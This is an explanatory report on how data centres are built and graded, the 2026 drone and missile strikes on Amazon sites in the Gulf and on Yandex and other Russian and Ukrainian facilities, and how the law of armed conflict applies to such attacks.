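# Protecting data centres from military attack: hardening, drone defence and geographic separation

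## How data centres work and what they were built to survive

A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. Banks, government agencies, health services and ride-hailing apps depend on data centres. Many of these users rent storage and computing power from a hyperscaler, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that runs very large cloud data centres worldwide.

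Data centre designers have long planned for power cuts, broken equipment and fire, but generally not for war. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and by October Ukraine and Russia were hitting each other's data centres, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Operators and governments now want ways to protect the buildings, or at least to keep services running after losing one. The options range from thicker walls to spare copies of the data in another country. How much any of them helps depends on what is inside a data centre and what it was already designed to survive.

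### The parts of a data centre

The computers stand in racks, tall metal cabinets arranged in rows in the data halls. According to *Design Parameters for Data Center Facilities*, by the structural engineer Eka Linwood (2023), a typical rack takes up about 0.6 by 1.2 metres of floor, holds up to 1,360 kilograms and is worth around $200,000. The rest of the building supplies the racks with electricity, removes their heat and connects them to outside networks.

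Transformers step down the high-voltage electricity from the grid, and switchgear routes it to the halls. If the grid fails, batteries take over almost instantly, but they usually last only minutes, long enough for standby generators to start. The generators can then power the site until their fuel runs out. Diesel is the traditional fuel, though gas is becoming more common, as Jacques Fluet of the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA) explained in Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *TIA-942-C Data Center Standard Brings a Host of Changes and Updates* (2024).

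Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Chillers, pumps and fans carry the heat away, and much of this equipment stands on the roof or in a yard because it has to release the heat into open air. The generators must be large enough to power the cooling plant as well as the computers. If cooling fails, the hall soon overheats and the machines shut down, even if they still have power.

Fire protection starts with detectors that draw in air and test it for traces of smoke. Suppression systems then release water, which can ruin electronics, or a gas that leaves them undamaged. The gas needs a closed room because it has to stay at an effective concentration for a set period, called the hold time.

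Data enters and leaves through optical fibre. Cables from outside connect to the building's internal cables in a "meet-me room". If a site loses every outside cable, its computers can keep running, but nobody outside can connect to them.

All this applies both to general cloud facilities and to sites built for artificial intelligence (AI), but the two use their machines differently. A cloud facility runs many separate jobs for many customers, and another building can often take over a job if it holds a copy of the data. To train an AI model, thousands of specialised processors work on a single job and exchange results continually, so they need to sit close together, with far more cabling and power per rack. Jonathan Jew, who edited the TIA's data-centre standard, described a design that needed 70,000 to 80,000 fibres between two rooms of AI equipment. Newer AI processors are also increasingly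 liquid-cooled, which brings pipes and pumps right up to the racks. Some sites do both kinds of work, including two that belong to the Russian internet company Yandex.

### Redundancy inside one site

Engineers guard against breakdowns by installing more equipment than the site needs. N is the number of units needed to carry the full load. If a site needs four generators, an N+1 design has five, so any one can fail or be out for servicing. A 2N design has eight, in two complete sets of four, each with its own switchgear and cables, so the site can keep running if it loses a whole set. Racks can draw on both sets if their servers have two power cords. Ken Brill, founder of the Uptime Institute, patented this arrangement, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Understanding data center tier classifications*.

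One spare generator makes a power shortfall much less likely. Suppose a site needs four generators, and each has a 1% chance of failing to start. With only four installed, the site falls short of power in about one grid failure in 25, and adding a fifth reduces that to about one in 1,000.

That arithmetic holds only if the generators fail independently. This is a reasonable assumption for a fault such as a worn starter motor, but not for a flood or an explosion that reaches all five at once. Engineers call a single event that disables several supposedly independent systems a common-cause failure. Adding a sixth generator to the same yard gives little protection against such an event, whereas putting distance or a strong wall between the units might help.

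### Regions, zones and recovery objectives

Cloud companies apply the same idea to whole buildings. An availability zone is one or more data centres with power and networking separate from those of other zones, and a region is several zones in one metropolitan area or country. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the zones back one another up against a local failure such as a fire or a power cut, but that customers are responsible for their own backups outside the region. Customers who spread a service across zones had followed the usual advice, but the March strikes disabled two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region together.

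How much backup a customer needs depends on two targets for recovering from a disaster. The recovery point objective is the longest period of recent data the customer accepts losing. The recovery time objective is the longest time it accepts for restoring the service. A shop that copies its orders to a distant site every hour can meet a recovery point objective of one hour. If it can tolerate being closed until the evening, its recovery time objective might be eight hours, and it can rent replacement computers after the disaster instead of paying to keep idle ones ready. A bank may tolerate a few hours' closure but not the loss of a single payment, so it would spend more on copying data and less on standby machines.

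### What the standards cover

Three sets of commercial standards shaped most thinking about what a data centre should withstand. All three grade a site mainly by how well it keeps running when its own equipment fails.

The best known is the tier system of the Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centres. The definitions in Uptime Institute's *Tier Certification* run as follows:

| Tier | What happens at the site |
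|---|---|
| I | The whole site shuts down for maintenance or repair. |
| II | Spare components exist, but maintenance still shuts the site down. |
| III | Staff can remove any component or supply path on a planned basis while the computers run. An unplanned fault can still stop them. |
| IV | No individual equipment failure or break in a supply path stops operations. |

"Individual" in the last row means that Tier IV protects against one failure at a time, which spare equipment handles well.

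Linwood gives availability targets of 99.741% for Tier II and 99.982% for Tier III, or about 23 hours and a little over an hour and a half of downtime a year. She then applies the Tier III target to earthquakes. Structural engineers design for a shock with a 10% chance of occurring in 50 years. Over those 50 years the target allows about three days of downtime in total, but because the shock probably won't happen in that time, a site could close for some 36 days after one and still meet the target on average. This method requires a probability, which seismologists can supply for earthquakes. Nobody has a comparable figure for a missile strike, and a war can bring several strikes in a week.

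Uptime Institute's rules on location are in a companion volume, *Data Center Site Infrastructure Tier Standard* (2010), which warns that the highest level of functionality "can be easily defeated by a local or regional disaster". The natural hazards it lists are floods, storms, earthquakes and volcanoes. Among human causes, it lists a higher risk for sites within three miles (about five kilometres) of an active runway, including military airfields, or beside a chemical plant or fireworks factory. It lists these risks under neighbouring properties and transport, so it treats explosions and falling aircraft as accidents. It leaves security in general to company management and regulators. Uptime's current list of what its assessors examine includes physical security and site location, but has no entry for blast or air attack.

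TIA-942, the American standard from the Telecommunications Industry Association, is broader. TIA says it covers site location, architecture, power, cabling, fire safety and security. Its four ratings resemble Uptime's tiers, and the top one requires "protection against single failure scenarios" and the highest level of security (TIA, 2024). The current edition, revision C of May 2024, made risk analysis a required part of choosing a site. An operator could include missile attack in that analysis, but when Fluet explained the change to the industry, his example was outdated flood maps. On 24 March 2026, after Gulf data centres had been damaged, TIA (2026) announced an addendum on cabling, cooling and electrical systems for AI facilities, due in mid-2027.

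The European equivalent is EN 50600, a series from the standards body CENELEC with a separate part on physical security. The current edition of that part, *EN 50600-2-5:2021* (2021), covers unauthorised access, intrusion, fires that start inside the data-centre spaces, and other environmental events inside or outside them. Designers give each space a protection class, so that an intruder meets one barrier after another on the way to the computers. CENELEC's *Information technology* (2014), an early public draft of the same part, listed electromagnetic interference, vibration, flooding, gas and dust as examples of environmental events, but not explosion.

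EN 50600 does not clearly exclude explosions. A blast in the street could count as an outside event, and an operator could raise it in the risk analysis that the standard requires. CENELEC's *Information technology* (2021), a related document on earthquakes, lists explosion among the indirect dangers that a tremor can set off. But the published scope does not list air attack as a separate category, and a site can earn a high grade under any of the three systems without anyone having calculated what a warhead would do to its roof.

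### Bombs and the vocabulary of defence

Before 2026, data centre guards mostly dealt with threats smaller than military attack. FacilitiesNet's *The Looming Threat Landscape for Data Centers* describes copper thieves, vandals, trespassers who test the guards' response times, vehicles that hit fences, and insiders with legitimate access. Broadband Breakfast's *Dateline Ashburn* reports that operators in Northern Virginia, which has a large cluster of data centres, prepared for terrorism but considered it one of the rarest threats.

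Explosives were still a known danger. US agents supplied an inert device to a man who planned to bomb an Amazon data centre, then arrested him (Data Center Frontier, *Foiled Plot to Attack Amazon Reflects Changing Nature of Data Center Threats*). Linwood expects developers who aim for Tier III or IV to assess blast risk separately from the tier requirements. They could borrow methods from government buildings, whose designers had designed against vehicle bombs for decades. According to the WBDG, an American guide to building design, the new federal building in Oklahoma City, which replaced one that a truck bomb wrecked in 1995, has setbacks, bollards, protective glazing and a strengthened structure.

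These features are examples of passive defence, which limits damage without stopping the weapon, through measures such as strong walls, burial, dispersal and spare capacity. Hardening is passive defence that changes a building or its equipment so that it keeps working after an attack or suffers less damage from it. Bollards and setbacks increase the standoff distance, the distance between an explosion and the structure, and blast pressure falls steeply as that distance grows. Active defence means stopping the weapon before it arrives, for instance by jamming a drone's signals or shooting it down.

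Neither kind of defence has a natural stopping point, since a larger bomb can always defeat a given wall. Military and government designers therefore begin by choosing a design-basis threat, the specified attack that a facility must withstand. Under older criteria from the GSA, the agency that manages US federal buildings, designers providing full protection calculate the pressures that the threats defined for a facility would put on its outer walls, and build the walls to resist them. Commercial data-centre grading has no common equivalent, so an owner can simply specify Tier III to a contractor but has to write the military requirement from scratch.

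Designing a data centre to withstand a truck bomb also gives limited protection against a drone, which can fly over the bollards and reach the roof. Uptime Institute's *Drones over data centers* (2026) describes drones as a recent threat to data centres and notes that aviation law severely limits how owners may respond. An operator can fortify its own site but usually cannot legally shoot a drone down.

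### Why the sites are hard to defend

The Council on Foreign Relations names three features that leave data centres exposed: their size, their fixed locations and the integration of their systems. Data centres have averaged roughly 9,300 square metres, somewhat more than a football pitch, and AI sites can be far larger. The Stargate campus in the UAE was originally planned to cover 26 square kilometres (ten square miles). Larger sites need more sensors and interceptors along the perimeter and more concrete for the roofs. One advantage of a large campus for the defender is that buildings can be spaced apart, though this takes up land and requires longer cables and pipes.

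Unlike aircraft, data centres also cannot be moved when danger rises. Most are above ground and hard to hide. Companies have a limited choice of where to build new ones, because each site needs a great deal of electricity and good fibre connections. Data centres are also expensive to replace, so in a war companies are left with locations that looked sound in peacetime.

Damage to a data centre is harder to contain because its systems depend on each other. The computers need power, cooling and fibre to work together, so an attack can stop them without hitting them. Even slight structural damage may be enough. Linwood warns that cracked concrete can close a building without weakening it, because fragments get into the computing equipment and dust clogs the cooling. Safety systems can add to the damage. At Amazon's sites in the Gulf, the fire suppression that followed the strikes caused water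 damage.

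## What the strikes in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine damaged

In 2026 Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf, Russia attacked them in Ukraine, and Ukraine attacked them in Russia. The owners usually reported which services had stopped but said little about the buildings. The attackers made larger claims and had reason to exaggerate. Satellite images, eyewitness videos and independent measurements of internet traffic help to check both accounts. Amazon's losses in March are the best documented, because the company posted updates on a public status page while its engineers tried to restore services.

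### Amazon's sites in March

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has one region in the UAE and another in Bahrain. On 1 March 2026, while Iran was firing at other countries in the Middle East in retaliation for US and Israeli attacks, drones directly struck two AWS facilities in the UAE. AWS confirmed the strikes in a statement quoted in CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict*. Around the same time, another drone struck close to a facility in Bahrain and damaged it too.

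Published accounts disagree about the hour of the strike. CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East* gives the time on AWS's status page as about 7:30 a.m. on the US East Coast (4:30 a.m. Pacific Standard Time, 16:30 in the UAE), so the first site was on fire by late afternoon local time. AWS at first said only that "objects" had hit the building, but by 3 March it had confirmed that they were drones.

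The impact threw off sparks and started a fire. Firefighters then shut off both the main power supply and the backup generators, leaving the site with at most a few minutes of battery power. Fire crews often do this because spraying water around live high-voltage equipment is dangerous. A second complete set of generators would not have helped, since the crew would have shut that off as well.

AWS said the strikes caused structural damage and disrupted power, and that fire suppression caused water damage in some cases. Business Insider, as summarised by CRN, reported that water inside one UAE site was more than an inch (2.5 centimetres) deep. Amazon evacuated its staff and closed off access to the building. The damage knocked out more than a dozen racks of EC2 servers, the computers that AWS rents to customers, and some other racks.

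At Linwood's figure of $200,000 a rack, replacing a dozen racks would cost about $2.4 million. A large cloud data centre can hold thousands of racks, so most of the machines that went offline probably survived the strike and stopped because they had no power or because nobody could safely run the building.

By the next morning two of the region's three availability zones were failing. Customers often could not put data into the region or get it out. S3, which stores files, and DynamoDB, a database service, returned errors or responded slowly. AWS classed about ten services as disrupted, 20 as degraded and another 50 as affected. The disrupted services included the web console and command-line tools that customers use to manage their systems, so some customers lost the usual means of moving their work elsewhere.

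On Monday 2 March AWS saw signs of recovery in some systems but could not say when power would return to the burnt site. Its engineers also had to check the stored data and repair damaged storage before they could reopen the two zones. A day later the console was working again and S3 was improving, but EC2 and DynamoDB still had high error rates. AWS expected a long recovery and told customers to restore their systems from backups in other regions.

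Business Insider attributed the closure of the second UAE site to an "indirect impact" that caused a small fire, whereas AWS counted both UAE sites as directly struck. The earlier description may reflect what staff knew on the first day. AWS's statement establishes that a drone can damage a data centre without hitting it. However, it lists the damage to all three facilities together, so it is unclear whether the Bahrain building suffered cracked walls, a power failure, flooding or some combination of these.

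### Later damage in Bahrain

AWS's Bahrain region was attacked again in the summer. In July Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed to have destroyed the company's main data hub in the country with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Satellite images published later that month appeared to confirm strikes on two AWS sites, according to Developpez.com's *Des images satellites semblent confirmer les affirmations de l'Iran* (2026), which counted this as the third reported attack of the year on Amazon's facilities in Bahrain. The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* (2026) drew the same conclusion from the images on 30 July, and Antipov (2026) reported the new damage in *Облачные провайдеры стали военной целью*, on the Russian security site SecurityLab.

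There is therefore fairly good evidence that the two buildings were damaged, but not that they were destroyed, because a satellite can photograph a burnt or broken roof but not the racks underneath. *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* (Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues) reports that Amazon declined to comment beyond the updates on its status page, which advised customers to avoid the damaged parts of its network.

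Amazon confirmed in an undated statement that the conflict had disrupted its Bahrain region and that many customers were already running their applications from other parts of the world. On 15 September it announced that customer data in one UAE zone and in every Bahrain zone was permanently lost, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. In March AWS had reported damage to only one facility in Bahrain, so the later attacks probably account for much of the difference. Work to recover data in the other two UAE zones was still under way in mid-September, more than six months after the first fire.

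### Yandex in October

Ukrainian drones hit three Yandex data centres in four days. Yandex, the largest technology company in Russia, runs a search engine, a taxi service, food delivery, payments and email, and rents computing power to other businesses through Yandex Cloud.

The first strike was at Sasovo, in the Ryazan region south-east of Moscow, on the night of 7–8 October. Yandex confirmed a fire and suspended operations there, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks* (2026). Its cloud division had at first told customers only about a power outage. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes eyewitness videos that appeared to show a fire at the machine-tool factory housing the data centre, and notes that the factory may have been the intended target. Russia's defence ministry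 said its air defences had intercepted drones over Ryazan that night, and local authorities reported no damage.

Yandex coped reasonably well with this first loss. It moved work to its other data centres, which were running normally. But it warned that customers might not be able to start new machines, and NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet traffic, measured connectivity on Yandex's network at about 70% of the usual level.

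On 9 October drones hit Yandex's data centre in Kaluga, south-west of Moscow. Yandex said the strike had completely disabled several modules, the separate units that make up the site, according to Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026). The site has a capacity of 63 megawatts (MW) and covers 1.4 million square feet (about 130,000 square metres), according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*.

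The third strike came overnight on 11 October, near Vladimir, east of Moscow. This time Yandex reported a complete shutdown and said its remaining infrastructure was unstable (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*). Yandex Cloud went into what the company called emergency mode. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst at Mobile Research Group quoted by Meduza, took this to mean that Yandex had used up its spare capacity.

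*Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) reviews the company's statements on each site, which amount to complete shutdowns at Sasovo and Vladimir and a partial one at Kaluga. The three sites have a combined capacity of about 115 MW. *Цели обработки данных* (2026), an article in the Russian business daily Kommersant, counts all of it as lost. That is probably too high if Kaluga really accounts for 63 MW, because part of that site kept working. Sasovo and Vladimir would then total about 52 MW, and the true loss would be between 52 and 115 MW.

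Ukraine did not comment on the Sasovo strike that day. Later that week, President Volodymyr Zelensky acknowledged attacks on Russian data centres and called them retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian ones, so both sides agree that Ukraine attacked Yandex.

### Five sites or six

Reports from October differ on how many data centres Yandex had. Antoniuk counted five on 8 October and six on 12 October. A photo caption in KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* refers to five large ones.

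The better figure for Yandex's data centres in October is six. Meduza accounts for each of them: the three that drones hit, a second site in the Vladimir region and two near Moscow. The lower count probably comes from an older list that left out the second Vladimir site, which is new. Yandex Cloud's *Yandex Neuro Scale 2025 Product Digest* (2025) announced a data centre of more than 40 MW close to the company's existing one in that region, with plans to open it to cloud customers as a new availability zone in 2026. Yandex Cloud (2026) repeated the plan in a product digest dated March.

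Yandex regularly held drills in which it shut down one of its six data centres and shifted the load to the others, according to BBC News Russian, which Meduza cites. If all six were the same size and equally busy, losing one would add 20% to the load on each of the other five. Losing three would double the load on the remaining three, which could cope only if they had been running at half capacity or less. This is only a rough guide, because the sites differ in size and Kaluga kept part of its capacity, but a company that has practised losing one site can still be far from ready to lose three.

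### Which services failed, and where

People in Russia could not order taxis or meals, open their email, reach stored files or use Alice, Yandex's voice assistant. Some Yandex Pay users could not access their money, and one wrote on social media that they had no money left for food. Yandex replied that the funds were safe but could not say when everything would work again.

Many of the other failures were at companies that rented space from Yandex. Yandex Cloud had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026, and the company did not say how many the strikes affected. Meduza lists the supermarket chain Magnit, the property site CIAN and the sports site Sports.ru among those whose services went down. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) adds the fast-food chain Vkusno i Tochka, several news sites, Pulkovo airport in St Petersburg and blood-sugar monitoring services for people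 with diabetes. Arbitration courts reportedly cancelled or postponed hearings (Associated Press, in Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'*, 2026).

The disruption spread to at least six other countries. People in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food through Yandex's apps, and users in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia reported similar problems. None of those countries had lost a data centre, but their residents depended on servers in Russia.

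### The state of repairs

Yandex had its key services working again by the end of October, about three weeks after the first strike, according to Карпенко's report for the Russian state news site Vesti, *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,55% данных на «Диске»* (2026). Stored data took longer to restore, and by 19 November users could reach 99.55% of the data on Yandex Disk, the company's file-storage service. By 2 December the figure for files had risen to 99.99%, according to *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* in the business daily Vedomosti (Ведомости, 2026).

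On 10 November, Yandex announced that it had restored 97.16% of Yandex Cloud business customers' data and could not recover the other 2.84%, as Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports. Yandex attributed the loss to critical equipment damage and a lack of backups on the platform. This is one of the company's clearest public admissions that the strikes ruined machines as well as cutting their power.

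These figures cover services and data, which Yandex could run from undamaged buildings, so they are little evidence of the condition of the damaged ones. After the first strike, Yandex could not confirm that the Sasovo equipment was repairable, according to ServerNews' *Беспилотник атаковал ЦОД «Яндекса» в Рязанской области* (2026). A day later it said it could hardly give a timeline for any of the damaged equipment.

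Outside estimates of how long repairs will take vary widely. An industry source told Kommersant that replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive, according to The Insider's summary, *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). On that estimate, some of it would not arrive until April 2027. Most of the experts in the Associated Press report expected repairs to take months, if not years.

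Smoke is one reason repairs could be slow. Specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) thought cooling systems that use outside air might have drawn soot into the electronics of Yandex's three supercomputers. They expected cleaning to take months and replacing any ruined AI chips to take years. Yandex had not disclosed whether the supercomputers were damaged, so this is an informed guess.

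Yandex also has few places to rent while it rebuilds. Even before the strikes, Russian customers wanted 150 to 200 MW more data-centre capacity than the market could supply, according to Kommersant.

### Other Russian sites

Ukraine later attacked data centres belonging to other Russian owners. On 14 October drones hit a data centre and AI hub in Balakovo, in the Saratov region, that belongs to Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank. KSL described the target of that day's strike as Russia's biggest data centre, but Tom's Hardware had earlier said the same of Kaluga. It is unclear whether the Balakovo site was in service or still under construction, so the strike is of little use as evidence about outages. A strike on an unfinished building can destroy expensive equipment and delay future capacity, but it does not take a working service offline.

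Four days later drones reached a data centre near St Petersburg that belongs to VK, the company behind the social network VKontakte. VK said all its services were working normally, according to CNews' *Украинские БПЛА ударили по дата-центру VK. Склад Ozon тоже атакован* (2026), which counted this as the fifth attack on a Russian data centre in less than two weeks. That may be true, since a company with several sites can often keep running without one, but it does not prove that the building was intact. The Associated Press found Yandex, Sberbank and VKontakte all reluctant to give details of their damage.

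In late October, Ukrainian drones struck a Russian finance ministry data centre that reportedly holds tax databases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone attacks hammer Russia's finance ministry data center*.

### Ukrainian data centres

Russia had begun striking data centres first. Antoniuk reports that its strikes on Ukrainian data centres began in September 2026 and damaged at least six that month. The owners included MiroHost, Parkovy, Data Group, Utels and Pautina, all much smaller than Amazon or Yandex. Some of the facilities had to shut down completely. Russian strikes also damaged infrastructure belonging to Kyivstar and Ukrtelecom, two of Ukraine's main telecommunications companies.

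A strike on 23 September cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in Kyiv and the surrounding region, according to Ukrainian officials. The Associated Press reports that the strikes also disrupted television broadcasts. Many of those affected in Ukraine lost their internet connection altogether, whereas most people in Russia could still get online but couldn't use particular services. Some of the difference probably comes from what Russia hit. When telecoms equipment and data centres fail together, it is hard to tell from the outage alone how much each contributed.

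Moscow justified the attacks by claiming that the facilities supported Ukraine's armed forces, and it made a similar claim about the most recent strike. On 2 December CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) reported that Russian drones had hit a data centre in Dnipro, which it said the Ukrainian military used to process intelligence and satellite images. This account is Russian, and the extent of the damage and the building's use remain unconfirmed.

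### Comparing the cases

| Case (2026) | Type of hit | Known damage | Sites affected | Length of outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, UAE, March | Direct at two sites, by AWS's account | Fire, power loss; structural and water damage | 2 | Data recovery unfinished after six months |
| AWS, Bahrain, March | Nearby | Physical damage, details unpublished | 1 | Region disrupted; hit again in July |
| AWS, Bahrain, July | Direct, by Iran's account | Damage visible from space | 2 | Data in all zones lost by September |
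| Yandex, October | Direct at Kaluga; at Sasovo the target may have been the surrounding factory | Fire at Sasovo; several modules disabled at Kaluga | 2 fully and 1 partly, out of 6 | About three weeks for key services |
| Sberbank, October | Reported hit | Undisclosed | 1 | Unclear |
| VK, October | Reported hit | Undisclosed | 1 | None, by VK's account |
| Ukrainian providers, September | Unclear | Some sites shut down completely | At least 6 | Unclear |

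In the best-documented cases, much of the harm came after the impact. At AWS's first site, a deliberate power cut and then water damage followed the blast and fire. At Yandex, smoke may have reached machines that the fire did not. Such a strike could leave a building's walls standing but stop its service for weeks, so fire compartments, drainage and a way to isolate power in one part of a site may matter as much as structural strength.

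Yandex lost several modules at Kaluga but kept the rest, while its sites at Sasovo and Vladimir stopped entirely. This is weak evidence for dividing a site into separate units. Yandex has not published how many drones reached each site or how the fires spread, so Kaluga may have fared better because of its design or by luck.

The outages seem to have depended more on how many sites were lost at the same time than on the damage at any one site. After Sasovo was hit, Yandex moved its work elsewhere and kept operating with restrictions. After Vladimir was hit, it told cloud customers to arrange capacity with its competitors. AWS also had serious trouble once two of its three zones in the UAE had failed. If VK's statement is accurate, it lost one site without apparent disruption, which fits the same pattern.

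Yandex's three weeks and Amazon's six months measure different things, so they do not show that Yandex repaired its buildings faster. Yandex's figure is the time it took to restore its main services, and it had three undamaged data centres to run them on. Amazon's covers the recovery of data from the damaged zones, while it urged customers to move to other regions. Amazon also had to deal with fresh attacks in Bahrain.

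Ukrainian drones reached Yandex's sites in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir in four days, although the three are more than 200 kilometres from one another. That distance makes it unlikely that a flood, a fire or a local power cut would stop two of them at once, but it gave less protection against drones.

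## Military customers, nearby bases and the choice of site

Iran and Russia both justified strikes on data centres by claiming that the buildings helped enemy armed forces. If that is true of a building, an attack on it can be lawful. Operators have some control over this because they decide which customers to accept, which buildings house their work and where to build.

### What makes a building a lawful target

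The law of armed conflict treats every object as either civilian or a military objective, and it allows attacks only on military objectives. Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, an object must meet two conditions to be a military objective. It must "make an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

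Whether a data centre is a military objective usually depends on its current use or its purpose, meaning its intended future use, because it is not military by nature as a warship is. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt apply this test to the March strikes in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. They argue that a data centre clearly contributes to military action if it processes military intelligence, supports operational planning or runs military AI, but not if it merely stores personnel records for park rangers. The building itself has to serve the military, so a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough. Past use is not enough either, so a site that trained an AI model before a war is not a target for that reason alone. It could be one if it is still refining the model for military operations, as the legal scholar Ioannis Kalpouzos argued in The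 Intercept (2026).

The advantage gained from an attack must also be military. Schmitt explains in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that economic loss, psychological effects and general pressure to end the war do not count. The United States also includes objects that sustain the enemy's war effort, such as oil exports that pay for it, but most states reject this view. The dispute could affect a site like the Russian finance ministry's data centre, which reportedly holds tax databases. An attacker might argue that taxes pay for the war, but most governments would reply that the link is too remote.

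Article 51 prohibits an attack, even on a military objective, if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This is the rule of proportionality. Under Article 57, attackers must also do everything feasible to check what they are hitting and must choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm.

The harm a data-centre strike does in this legal sense is hard to assess. Klonowska and Schmitt would count deaths from a loss of medical services, but not the trouble people in Dubai had in reaching their bank accounts, unless it led to something like severe hunger. States disagree about lost data. According to CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, a legal guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, Germany, Finland, Norway and Romania extend the protection of civilian objects to civilian data, while Israel, Denmark and Chile do not regard data as an object.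 Only some governments would therefore count the permanent loss of Amazon customers' data as damage in itself.

### Which states are bound

Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol, as are Bahrain and the UAE, which joined in 1983 according to *Between Norm and Protection* by TRENDS, an Abu Dhabi think tank. Iran, Israel and the United States are not. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2026) explains that the core targeting rules still bind them as customary law, which grows out of the consistent practice of states. Sources disagree on whether the protocol applies to the Gulf war, but the two-part test is the same either way. TRENDS holds that the whole protocol applies, whereas Just Security's *Expert Q&A* says it does not because key participants never joined.

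The difference between treaty and custom matters more for reprisals, which are unlawful acts meant to make an enemy stop its own violations. The protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Zelensky called Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centres retaliation, but retaliation cannot justify them in law, and each site would still have to meet the test. Custom is less settled, but Schmitt argues that a reprisal may only be aimed at the state that broke the law, so Iran could not answer American violations by attacking a desalination plant in Kuwait. The same reasoning would seem to protect a data centre in Bahrain, although Iran might reply that the data centre's owner is American.

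### A cloud site with mixed customers

If an air force rents a twentieth of the racks in one building of a four-building campus to analyse surveillance images, that whole building is a military objective on the majority view. The other three remain civilian, because an attacker must judge each structure separately. If the air force moves its work elsewhere and there is no good reason to expect it back, the building it used becomes civilian again.

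Lawyers disagree about whether damage to the other 95% of the racks in that building counts as civilian harm. The United States and Israel exclude it if an attacker cannot hit the military part alone, while the ICRC includes it. Both approaches count harm to people in the building and to civilian buildings nearby.

Sources disagree about whether backups affect this calculation. Klonowska and Schmitt reason that if copies of the military data exist at several sites, destroying one site gains the attacker little, so less civilian harm is needed to make the attack excessive. If they are right, keeping spare copies of military data strengthens the legal protection of each building that holds one. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, says however that the assessment of military advantage must disregard redundancy.

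An attacker would rarely know these details. RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes in *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* that hyperscalers do not publish lists of their clients or where they run each client's work, which can move between regions. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that even the providers may not know what a given data centre supports.

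Uncertainty about who a data centre's customers are favours the building, because Article 52(3) presumes that a normally civilian object is civilian if there is doubt. But it can also weaken the protection that proportionality gives, because attackers have to weigh only the harm they can foresee. Attackers who don't know that a hospital is a customer will find it hard to foresee the loss of its records.

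### Iran's reasons and the experts' readings

Iran has given several reasons for attacking data centres. After the March strikes, its Fars News Agency said the aim in Bahrain was to identify the role of such centres in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). Klonowska and Schmitt object that an attacker must establish that role before attacking.

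On 31 March the Revolutionary Guard threatened 18 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. It called American technology and AI firms "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets" (bne IntelliNews, *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*). Amazon was not on the list, but in April the Guard said it had struck the company's Bahrain data centre in retaliation for assassinations (Ynetnews, *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*).

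Iran gave a different reason for the July missile attack in Bahrain, calling it retaliation for US strikes on a nuclear plant under construction at Darkhovin (w.media, *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*, 2026). The Guard later said it had destroyed an Amazon "intelligence data centre" that supplied information to the US army, according to NDTV's *Iran claims it attacked Amazon data centre in Bahrain*. Only the claims about military support are relevant to the two-part test, and Iran has published no evidence for them.

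RUSI infers that Iran carried out the March strikes to harm Gulf states that had promoted themselves as safe places to invest, to disrupt ordinary life, and for a chance to damage or reveal military capabilities. RUSI thinks Iran very probably did not know whether American or Israeli forces used the sites, so it could have had little confidence that the strikes would harm their operations.

Experts also differ on whether the strikes were lawful. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told Desmarais (2026), in *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war*, that the sites were very likely purely civilian, which would make the attack unlawful. Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* on the international law site Opinio Juris, call the strikes likely war crimes. They argue that even proven military use might not have made them lawful,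 since a drone or missile cannot pick out the military servers in a shared building. RUSI and UNIDIR are more cautious, and both accept that a mixed data centre can be a lawful target if it meets the test. Klonowska and Schmitt say there is too little public information for a final judgement.

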